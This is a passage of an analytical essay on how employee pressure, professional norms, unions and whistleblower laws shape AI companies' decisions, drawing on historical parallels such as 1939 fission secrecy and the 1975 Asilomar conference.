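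Facial recognition shows how difficult it is to tell whether pressure changed a decision. In February 2018, researchers published evidence that commercial systems worked less well on women and people with darker skin. That May, civil rights groups asked Amazon to stop selling its system to governments, and in June about 500 of its employees signed a letter with a similar demand. Amazon kept selling to the police for another two years. In June 2020, during nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all restricted or ended sales of the technology within days of each other. Amazon made its one-year ban on police use indefinite in May 2021.

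The employees' letter is unlikely to have been enough by itself, given the two-year delay. Because three competitors moved at almost the same time, a common cause, such as the national protests, is more likely than three separate victories by staff. But the earlier pressure may have been necessary. Boag and colleagues argue that years of research and campaigning had given companies a well-developed option by the time the protests began. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) summarises research that reached a similar conclusion, in which non-profit groups encouraged activism by workers and investors before public pressure changed the companies' practices.

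The same research complicates the Maven case, where employees leaked information to journalists and signed their letter after the press reports appeared. To separate the effect of staff from that of the media, a researcher would have to decide how to count a news story that existed only because an employee had talked to a reporter.

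## Does it still work as the field grows, spreads and automates its research?

Informal pressure works best among a small number of people who know and need each other, and AI research looks less like that every year. More developers can build powerful models, the leading companies employ thousands of people, conferences receive more papers than their reviewers can comfortably read, and AI does much of the work that engineers used to do. These changes affect pressure in different ways. For example, a large company is more likely to employ somebody who will start a petition, but the petition will probably represent a smaller share of its staff.

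### Why one developer can undo a shared restraint

Some restraints fail as soon as one developer breaks them. If five companies agree not to release a model that could help people make biological weapons, and one releases it anyway, the other four companies' restraint no longer protects anyone. If each developer independently has a 5% chance of breaking the agreement in a given year, the chance that all N developers keep it that year is 0.95^N.

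| Developers | Chance that all keep the agreement | Risk each could pose if the group is to have a 77% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 5% |
| 20 | 36% | 1.3% |
| 100 | Under 1% | 0.3% |

Each member of a group of 20 therefore has to be about four times as reliable as each member of a group of five. Adding years lowers the chance of success just as adding members does, so even the group of five has only a 28% chance of keeping the agreement for five years.

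Real developers don't act independently. If the same event, such as a war, would lead them all to break the agreement, they will tend to break it together, and the agreement is more likely to survive a year without such an event than these figures suggest. Rivalry matters mostly after the first breach, when the others have less reason to comply. Some norms also keep most of their value after a few breaches. For example, if one of five companies doesn't publish system cards, readers can still use those from the other four.

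A developer might break an agreement out of greed, but an honest mistake is enough. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group in which everyone wants to act only if acting would benefit the world. Nobody knows the true value of the action, so each person makes an estimate that may be too high or too low. If any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for everybody. When each has a probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of them does so is

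1 − (1 − p)^N

In their example, the action has a true value of −1, and the errors in people's estimates of that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single person would mistake the action for beneficial about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake rises to about 50% with four people and 97% with 20, even though nobody has become more careless or selfish.

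The remedy is to treat other people's restraint as evidence. A developer tempted to release something that several competent rivals have withheld should ask what those rivals noticed. In one version of the model, each member of a group of four should act only if the estimated benefit is at least as large as the standard deviation of the errors. People can also pool their evidence, vote, or defer to an institution. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss the dangers. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines.

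The same advice would silence some valuable dissenters. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought that would be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues admitted that the world might not have been better off if everyone in the past had followed their principle. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses that admission against them, while *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to treating the curse as a flaw inherent in all agents. For AI, it seems reasonable to apply the principle more strictly to releasing a model than to criticising one, because a company can answer a mistaken critic but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

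### Szilard, Joliot-Curie and the fission papers

Physicists tried to keep this kind of agreement in 1939. They had just learned that a neutron could split a uranium atom. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split further atoms in a chain reaction, and somebody might build a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Under his plan, they would still send their papers to journals, to establish who discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

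According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard won over nearly everyone he needed. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first responded to the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!", but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold Columbia's papers. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but went along with it. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, as did a rival group in Washington.

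Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused in early April, replying that the proposal was reasonable but had come too late. Later that month they published an estimate that each split released three or four neutrons. Columbia's physicists then published as well. The French figure was too high, but it persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research on uranium.

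Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, attributed the refusal to a single letter that had already appeared in print. Weart found several other reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. His team also feared that others would publish first, which could make it harder to raise money for research on nuclear power. An American news release had already wrongly credited the Washington group with the French team's discovery. The team also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics community. They might have found a request from Fermi or Bohr more believable.

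Joliot-Curie's low estimate of the danger fits the unilateralist's curse, but his fear of losing credit was ordinary competition. The size of the group can't explain the failure either. When the French first reported that uranium released neutrons, only one other group, at Columbia, was doing a similar experiment. If each group had a 5% chance of publishing, both would have kept quiet 90% of the time, so the chance that the French would publish must have been much higher than 5%. A small field with strong rivalry and poor communication can fail just as badly as a large one.

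A second attempt succeeded in 1940. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors and asked them to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published on fission, without government involvement. German troops were defeating France at the time, which had changed many minds. Physicists had also begun to hold back individual results, including Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could help sustain a reaction. German scientists later reached the opposite conclusion from their own experiments and relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of.

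Breit needed the cooperation of only a few people, because nearly every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office. AI researchers can post a paper or a model online without an editor's approval. A website such as Hugging Face can remove a model, as it did with GPT-4chan, but the model's developer can publish it somewhere else.

### Rivals abroad and models anyone can download

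Only a handful of companies can build the most capable models, which might make an agreement among them manageable, but others soon catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) had put the average gap at about four months in September.

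Suppose the staff of every leading American company persuade their managers to withhold a model with a dangerous skill. If open-weight developers don't share their worry, anyone may be able to download a comparable model three or four months later. The staff would have won a delay, which is much less than they asked for but could be well worth having if, for example, software makers used the time to repair flaws the model can exploit. The estimate of three or four months is rough, because these scores combine many abilities and open models may be further behind, or closer, on the dangerous skill.

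Employees of an American company have no leverage over managers at a Chinese one. They can only hope that Chinese researchers share some of their norms, as is sometimes the case. In 2025, Boaz Barak listed DeepSeek among the developers that had published the kind of safety report xAI omitted. Chinese researchers also organised quickly during the NeurIPS boycott, though they were defending their right to take part rather than trying to restrain anyone's technology.

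Even if some peers abroad would cooperate, managers at home can point to those who might not. Axios reported that American companies and policymakers were worried that open-weight models were pushing advanced capabilities beyond the control of any single company or government. An engineer who objects to a project then has to persuade a manager both that the project is wrong and that refusing to do it will change what happens in the world.

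### More signatures, smaller shares

Just over 700 signatories made up more than 90% of OpenAI's staff in 2023, but the same number would be a tiny minority at Google. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quoted Andrew Trask's estimates of how many employees at each company had signed "Pacing the Frontier" by the evening of 28 July 2026. Trask counted the names on the letter's website and took employee numbers from LinkedIn. The table compares these estimates with figures for three earlier letters. For Google's two letters, it uses the total workforce of its parent company, Alphabet, which was about 85,000 in the spring of 2018 and about 190,000 at the end of 2025.

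| Letter | Signatures | Employees | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 | About 85,000 | 4.7% |
| OpenAI, return of Sam Altman, 2023 | Over 700 | About 770 | Over 90% |
| Google, classified military work, 2026 | About 1,000 | About 190,000 | 0.5% |
| Anthropic, "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI, "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
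| Google DeepMind, "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Google employees' 2026 letter had three-quarters fewer signatures than their Maven letter, but the share of staff who signed fell by almost nine-tenths. Matching the Maven rate would have taken nearly 9,000 signatures. Published counts of the Maven signatures range from 3,000 to 5,000, or 3.5% to 5.9% of staff, so the drop is large whichever count is right.

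The July percentages are approximate, partly because LinkedIn figures depend on what people put in their profiles. Trask labelled the third group "Google / DeepMind", so some of the 199 may have worked elsewhere in Google, in which case DeepMind's true rate was below 1.9%. Some employees may also never have had the chance to sign, because the organisers collected most of the names before they published anything. A low rate therefore doesn't mean that most employees disagreed with the letter.

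Who signs can matter more than how many do. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, and that far more than 4% of the best-known names had signed. A company's workforce also includes lawyers, salespeople and office managers. If 1,500 of OpenAI's employees did research and all 350 signers were among them, 23% of its researchers would have signed. If everyone who signed Google's April letter had worked at DeepMind, they would have made up about a tenth of DeepMind's staff.

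When managers decide whether to give in to employees' demands, they consider how many people might leave and how hard they would be to replace. Larger companies are in a better position to refuse. Losing 350 people would have removed almost half of OpenAI's staff in 2023, but about one in 30 by July 2026. A larger company also usually has more people who can take over someone's work, and it can often wait longer for replacements.

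Growth does make dissent more likely to start. Suppose one employee in 1,000 is willing to be the first to sign a petition. There is about a 54% chance that a company with 770 employees has at least one such person, while a company with 10,473 almost certainly has one. The unilateralist's curse follows the same arithmetic. Large companies should therefore expect more petitions and leaks, most of them supported by only a small fraction of the staff.

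### When a conference put every author's name in public

Reputation also governs small decisions, such as whether a researcher submits a weak paper. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had long relied on it. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee wrote that researchers normally held back weak papers because they knew how high the conference's standard was. AI had made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them, and the committee feared that newcomers to the field would not show the same restraint.

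For its 2027 meeting, STOC ended the anonymous reviewing it had introduced in 2023. It made every submission public under its authors' names, partly because authors "should be willing to stand behind their work". Each author could appear on at most five papers, and every paper needed a 20 to 30 minute video of an author explaining it. The committee could enforce the limit and the video requirement, but naming authors relied on reputation, since colleagues would see who had submitted a bad paper.

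STOC had received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and the committee thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable forecast for 2027. The public list showed 1,665 papers. The committee has 99 members, so each would have to read about 17 papers if every paper had one reader, or about 50 if every paper had three.

So public names and a limit of five did not keep submissions close to their old level. They may still have prevented some, but nobody knows how many papers STOC would have received under the old rules. For a rough comparison, submissions rose by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences, and tripled to 60,000 at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. STOC's doubling falls between these figures. But its deadline came later than SODA's and ITCS's, when researchers had better AI models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the new rules.

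The number of papers is also weak evidence of their quality. AI was helping researchers solve problems that had been open for decades, and some of the extra submissions probably contained good work that nobody could have produced a year earlier. Concern for reputation may have kept out the worst papers even while the total doubled. To test that, someone would have to compare the share of wrong or poorly understood papers with the share in earlier years, and the list alone doesn't provide those figures.

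ICLR's experience suggests that reputation is weakest as a check on newcomers, who risk little by submitting a poor paper because few people will remember their names. The conference has always revealed authors' names after review, even on rejected papers, yet submissions have grown enormously. When explaining its 2027 rules, ICLR reported that about 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author qualified to review for the conference. It rejected a quarter of these without a full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers whose authors were on the programme committee. Many papers in this group were excellent, though, so the organisers didn't want to exclude newcomers. Instead, they limited new authors to one paper without a qualified co-author.

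Limiting papers per author doesn't limit the number of authors. ICLR's general limit of 20 papers could have affected fewer than 0.2% of the previous year's authors. STOC's limit is much tighter. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow warned in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that it could hurt students whose adviser works on many papers. He also worried that the videos would count against non-native English speakers.

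Reputation can also encourage people to submit more papers, because researchers gain standing from long publication lists. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) repeats the old joke that "Deans can't read but they can count." A group of theory faculty has asked departments to consider at most three of a candidate's papers from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. If departments agree, a researcher will gain much less from a fourth paper. The limit may work better than embarrassment, because it would affect newcomers who want jobs as much as established researchers with a reputation to protect.

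### Automation and staff leverage

In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, Axios reported. By September the share was over 90%, according to Anthropic's October securities filing. The company also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

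Staff lose leverage if a company can use AI to do the work of people who leave. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Beatrice Nolan that companies wanted to move money into AI and thought it might even replace engineers. A DeepMind researcher quoted in the same article said automation was shrinking the industry's workforce, which made it harder to mount the kind of resistance that had ended Google's work on Maven.

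Automation also makes it harder to block a project by refusing to work on it. For example, a weapons project that needs 30 engineers will stall if only ten qualified people at the company are willing to take part, unless managers persuade the objectors or hire others. But if AI agents do most of the programming and the project needs only six engineers, managers can staff it from those ten without changing any objector's mind.

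Each remaining engineer also produces far more. According to Anthropic's filing, the amount of code contributed per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was over 45 times the 2024 level. How much work a company loses when an engineer leaves depends on how easily someone else can take over. It loses a day's work if a colleague can learn to direct the same agents in a day, but it could lose months if only the person leaving understands what the agents have built.

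The leading companies were not yet shrinking, however. OpenAI had over 13 times as many employees in July 2026 as in November 2023. Managers who are still hiring thousands of people have some reason to care what potential recruits think of them. No company openly replaced objectors with AI in the main disputes of 2026, so the argument that automation weakens staff rests more on how the work is changing and what employees say than on any particular case where staff lost.

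The best researchers may gain leverage at the same time. Curi argued that any deal a leading company makes with the government or its rivals may have to satisfy its top scientists too. Some of them have enormous pay, vesting schedules that can reduce what they give up by leaving, and considerable freedom to criticise company strategy in public. As long as AI is better at routine work than at choosing what to work on, people who choose well become more valuable. ICLR's organisers thought that current systems had "poor taste in research questions". If that changes, the best researchers will become easier to replace too.

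Leverage is less dependable when a few people hold it than when it is spread among many. Suppose a company has ten researchers it can't afford to lose, and each has a 5% chance of threatening to resign over a contract. There is a 40% chance that at least one will, and one may be enough. But another of the ten might threaten to leave if the company turns the contract down. These researchers may also own a lot of shares and disagree with most of their colleagues. Ordinary employees would have to win over the few people managers fear losing, as Alex Turner tried to do with Jeff Dean.

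Automation could also reduce the number of people who know about a project. If each person who knows has a 1% chance of telling outsiders, a project with 500 staff has a 99% chance of becoming public, while one with five staff and many AI agents has a 5% chance. Companies would find it easier to protect dangerous information, such as how to make a weapon. But a contract like Maven, which many of Google's employees discovered through an internal mailing list, could more easily stay secret until it was too late to object.

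## Can informal pressure be made lasting and accountable?

Google could drop its ban on weapons work in 2025 because nobody outside management had the authority to stop it. In the 1970s, by contrast, biologists asked one another to pause some genetic experiments, and two years later the US government's main funder of medical research was enforcing rules based on their advice. AI researchers and their supporters have looked to unions and whistleblower laws for similar backing. By December 2026, DeepMind's staff in London were still waiting for a union ballot, and the new whistleblower laws protected only certain warnings made to certain people.

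### From a letter in *Science* to a condition of funding

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different species and have bacteria copy the result, and nobody knew whether this might create a new disease. Researchers who heard about the technique at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. The Academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already put off an experiment with DNA from a monkey tumour virus after other scientists objected.

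In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and the other would copy DNA from animal viruses. Some signers were giving up work they had planned, which made the request more believable. The signers had no power over anyone else, but as far as is known, other researchers complied.

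In the letter, Berg's group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biomedical research, to set up a committee and consider guidelines, so that a formal authority would take over while the pause was still new. The NIH created the committee that October.

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow the pause. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments needed ordinary laboratory care, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. They wanted scientists to go on avoiding the most dangerous experiments. They were probably motivated by fear of lawsuits as well as conscience, because lawyers at the meeting had warned them that they could be sued if somebody was hurt.

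The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. Universities that took its money had to set up committees to review the experiments, and a scientist who broke the rules could lose funding. The NIH used this power in 1981, when it took grants away from Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had tried a genetic treatment on two patients abroad without the necessary approval. The NIH relaxed many of the rules as evidence suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated, but a revised version is still in force half a century later.

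Although the guidelines succeeded, they bound only people who depended on the NIH, and a company that paid for its own research could ignore them. Congress considered bills to cover everyone in 1977 and 1978 but passed none, so companies followed the rules voluntarily.

Almost all frontier AI research falls into that gap, because investors and customers pay for it. A biologist had to describe planned experiments to the NIH to get a grant, whereas AI companies keep their training runs secret. In 1974 a few months' delay postponed some papers, but a similar delay could cause an AI company to lose customers to rivals, some of them in China, where an American funder has no influence. Governments do spend a lot on AI as customers, but in 2026 the Pentagon used its spending to get limits removed from contracts.

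In January 2017, AI researchers met at Asilomar and drew up 23 principles, one of which called for avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Thousands of people signed the principles, but no funder made them a condition of a grant.

### The union campaign at DeepMind

Staff who want more than a promise can ask their employer to recognise a union, which it then has a legal duty to negotiate with. DeepMind employees in London began organising in February 2025, when Google's parent company dropped the weapons ban. In May 2026 they asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. The CWU said the staff wanted to end the Israeli and US militaries' use of Google's AI (Alliance News, *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*, 2026). A DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionise and that the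 request was at a very early stage.

Google refused voluntary recognition two weeks later but offered talks through Acas, a public conciliation service. According to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), the employees also wanted Google to restore its old commitment on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body and let staff refuse projects on moral grounds.

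The talks went badly, and John Chadfield of the CWU complained that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the tribunal that decides disputes over recognition. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report, says the application covers about 1,000 people in product-focused roles. Management replied that it had listened to staff who wanted a union and to those who didn't, and had "acted in good faith from the outset".

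The CAC's guidance, *Statutory Recognition*, explains what happens next:

1. The CAC checks that at least 10% of the proposed group already belong to the unions. For 1,000 people, that means 100 members.
2. The unions and Google try to agree on which jobs the union would represent. If they can't, the CAC decides, giving priority to what is compatible with effective management.
3. If more than half of the group are members, the CAC can normally recognise the unions without a vote. Otherwise it orders a secret ballot.
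4. The unions win if a majority of those voting say yes.

The last step became much easier in April 2026. Until then, a union needed yes votes from a majority of voters and from at least 40% of the whole group, according to the government's announcement, *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*. In a group of 1,000 people, that meant at least 400 yes votes. Now a majority of voters is enough, so if only 300 people vote, the union needs 151 yes votes.

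The unions are taking a risk, though, because once the CAC accepts their application, they can't make another for the same group for three years, even if they withdraw. If each stage takes the standard time, the process lasts about 70 working days, which would put a ballot in late February 2027. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), the vote had yet to take place on 1 December, and 1,200 staff were covered.

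A secret ballot would provide better evidence of staff opinion than any of the petitions at Google. Nobody would have to wait for colleagues to sign first, and people who privately supported military work could say so as safely as those who opposed it. Staff would also have a protection that petitioners lack, because Google may not dismiss or threaten anyone to influence the result while the CAC is considering the application. If Google did so and then ignored an order to remedy it, the CAC could recognise the unions without a vote.

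The law also gives unions the right to ask for access to workplaces. After the law changed, Google agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

### Would Google have to negotiate over ethics?

A union that wins recognition through the CAC gets the right to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, unless both sides agree to include other subjects. In a 2016 case, a CAC official reminded the two sides that the panel deciding how they should bargain "must confine itself to bargaining over pay, hours and holidays" (*Method Decision*). According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's management has made the same argument to staff, and on this point management is right.

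The unions could still get a conscience clause, a contract term that lets an employee refuse certain work on ethical grounds. They might accept a smaller pay rise in exchange for one, or threaten to strike. British law protects strikers only if their dispute is mainly about employment matters, such as terms and conditions or how an employer allocates work. A dispute over a right to refuse military projects might qualify. A strike to make Google stop supplying Israel's military probably wouldn't, because that demand is about whom Google sells to.

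If Google agreed to a conscience clause and wrote it into employment contracts, an employee could sue the company for breaking it. Google could not remove the promise by publishing new principles.

The hard part would be deciding what counts as participation. This problem arose under Britain's Abortion Act 1967, which lets people with a conscientious objection refuse to participate in treatment, except in an emergency. Two Glasgow midwives argued that this also excused them from supervising staff who were caring for abortion patients. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that the right covered hands-on care but not management or support.

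A similarly narrow conscience clause at DeepMind would protect an engineer whom a manager told to adapt Gemini for a military customer. It wouldn't protect someone who trains the general model, which the military may also use. A broad clause would cover that person too, but an objector might then have to refuse most of the job, and Google could reasonably ask why it should keep paying them. Under either clause, managers could still give a military project to volunteers, so protecting objectors wouldn't necessarily stop the project.

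The evidence about how Google might respond is thin. Steinhorn relied largely on two anonymous union supporters and on Sofia Liguori, who had resigned from DeepMind over its military work. The two supporters thought the bad publicity after Liguori's resignation might have made management more cautious about opposing the union. All three believed staff had leverage because researchers are hard to replace. Steinhorn also reported that DeepMind was looking to amend contracts that forbid staff from ever disparaging it, after Liguori made the clause public. Amending the contracts would be a concession to one former employee's campaign, although similar clauses had already embarrassed OpenAI in 2024.

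### Which warnings does the law protect?

Whistleblower laws offered little help to signers of the "Right to Warn" letter because the dangers they feared "weren't illegal yet" (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, lets some employees report a "catastrophic risk" even if nobody has broken the law. The risk must be that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. It must also arise from a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

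Only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents can make such a report. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that nobody yet knows how many people this includes. A court could decide that it covers everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed the group. Luskin (2025) criticised the narrow definition but welcomed the requirement for a secure way to report concerns inside the company.

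| Disclosure | Does SB 53 protect it? |
|---|---|
| A safety researcher tells California's attorney general that a model could help someone make a biological weapon | Yes, with reasonable cause to believe it |
| Any employee tells the attorney general that a large developer is breaking its own published safety framework | Yes, because that is a breach of the law |
| A contractor who tests models reports the same things | Probably not |
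| An employee warns about people using a model for very large cyberattacks | Not as a catastrophic risk, because humans are directing the model |
| An employee warns about a lawful military use of a model | No |
| An employee takes a concern to a journalist or a private evaluator such as METR | No |

SB 53's exclusion of lawful federal activity matters most for the disputes of 2026. Staff at Google and OpenAI were worried about surveillance and weapons that the government might use legally, and the law does not help them with that.

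Sayidali and colleagues describe a case that shows another limit. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and concerns, and accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies. Harm to children from a chatbot would probably not count as a catastrophic risk, because it would usually build up over many separate conversations.

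When SB 53 does apply, it makes retaliation much easier to prove. An employee has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The state can fine an employer only $10,000 for retaliating, a trivial sum for a frontier company, but employees can also sue for damages and ask a court to block the dismissal. It is too early to know how well this works. California's attorney general doesn't have to start publishing summaries of the reports until January 2027.

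Federal protection was still only a proposal in August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley had introduced a bipartisan bill in May 2025, and Sayidali and colleagues were urging Congress to strengthen and pass the current proposals.

The European Union goes further in some respects. Since August 2026 its general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. LawAI points out that it protects contractors, former employees and relatives who might suffer retaliation. People can go public if they have good reason to believe that the danger is imminent, or if the authorities fail to act in time. That comes close to the fourth principle of "Right to Warn", which no frontier company would accept voluntarily. But the report must concern a breach of EU law, and it is unclear how much the directive would help an engineer in San Francisco. The directive doesn't apply in Britain, although a 1998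 law there protects some warnings about dangers to health or safety even if no law has been broken.

### The objection that nobody elected them

Stronger rights for researchers would also give more power to people nobody chose. Senator Edward Kennedy made this complaint about Asilomar in 1975, saying that scientists had been making public policy in private. Most people at the meeting wanted to do the experiments, and they barely discussed whether society wanted them done.

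The AI version of the objection is harsher, because the researchers with the most leverage are also extremely well paid. An elected government may decide that its armed forces need a certain system. If a dozen researchers can block it by threatening to leave a company, they have more influence over defence policy than millions of voters. They may also be overruling colleagues who believe, just as conscientiously, that military work is a duty.

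The usual reply is that people who refuse to work on something are deciding only how to use their own labour. A surgeon who won't perform cosmetic operations doesn't stop other surgeons from performing them. Many democracies have excused even conscripts who objected to fighting, and an engineer with an ordinary employment contract owes the state much less than a conscript does.

This reply works well for military contracts as long as someone else can do the job. When Google signed its classified deal, the Pentagon also had agreements with six other AI companies. If everyone who signed the April letter had refused to work on Google's contract, they would have inconvenienced Google, but the government could have continued its policy. A conscience clause is easy to defend for the same reason, and it leaves colleagues free to volunteer.

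The argument that each person withholds only their own labour is weaker if people refuse together at every company that could do the work. "We Will Not Be Divided" asked Google and OpenAI to join Anthropic in refusing the Pentagon's terms, and if xAI's staff had won the same demand, the Pentagon might have had no frontier supplier on those terms. Even then, the government could have accepted the limits, hired its own engineers or asked Congress for the power to compel the companies. The researchers would have made its policy slower and more expensive, but not impossible. But a delay of several years can amount to a veto if a war starts in the meantime, so the argument isn't enough.

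The reply also doesn't cover everything that DeepMind's staff want. An employee who asks to be excused from military work is making a personal choice, but one who asks Google to end all such work is also choosing for colleagues, shareholders and customers. The second request may be reasonable, but it needs a different justification, such as evidence that most of the staff agree. A union ballot could help, though a yes from 151 people out of 1,000 would not be very convincing, and people can vote for a union without supporting every demand its organisers make.

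Staff pressure over a company's lobbying is harder to defend as a refusal to work. A policy researcher who won't draft a misleading briefing is withholding labour, but the OpenAI researchers who say they helped move the company towards supporting state regulation used their importance to the company to change what it told lawmakers. Voters hadn't asked the researchers to do that, or OpenAI's executives to lobby, so the pressure only changed which unelected people shaped the company's position.

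Greg Brockman's donation raises fewer difficulties. The employees who objected couldn't stop him from spending his own money. By persuading him not to, they reduced one very rich person's influence on an election without replacing it with their own. Staff who get a company to back a bill, by contrast, increase their own influence. Legislators still decide whether to pass the bill, but they can't judge the company's support properly unless they know whether it reflects new evidence about the technology or an effort to keep valuable employees happy.

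Cambridge, Massachusetts, addressed Kennedy's complaint. In 1976 its city council halted some recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of local residents to study the risks. After months of questioning scientists on both sides, the panel recommended allowing the work under the NIH's rules with some extra precautions, and in February 1977 the council made those conditions law. Biologists had raised the alarm and supplied most of the evidence, but the elected council made the decision.
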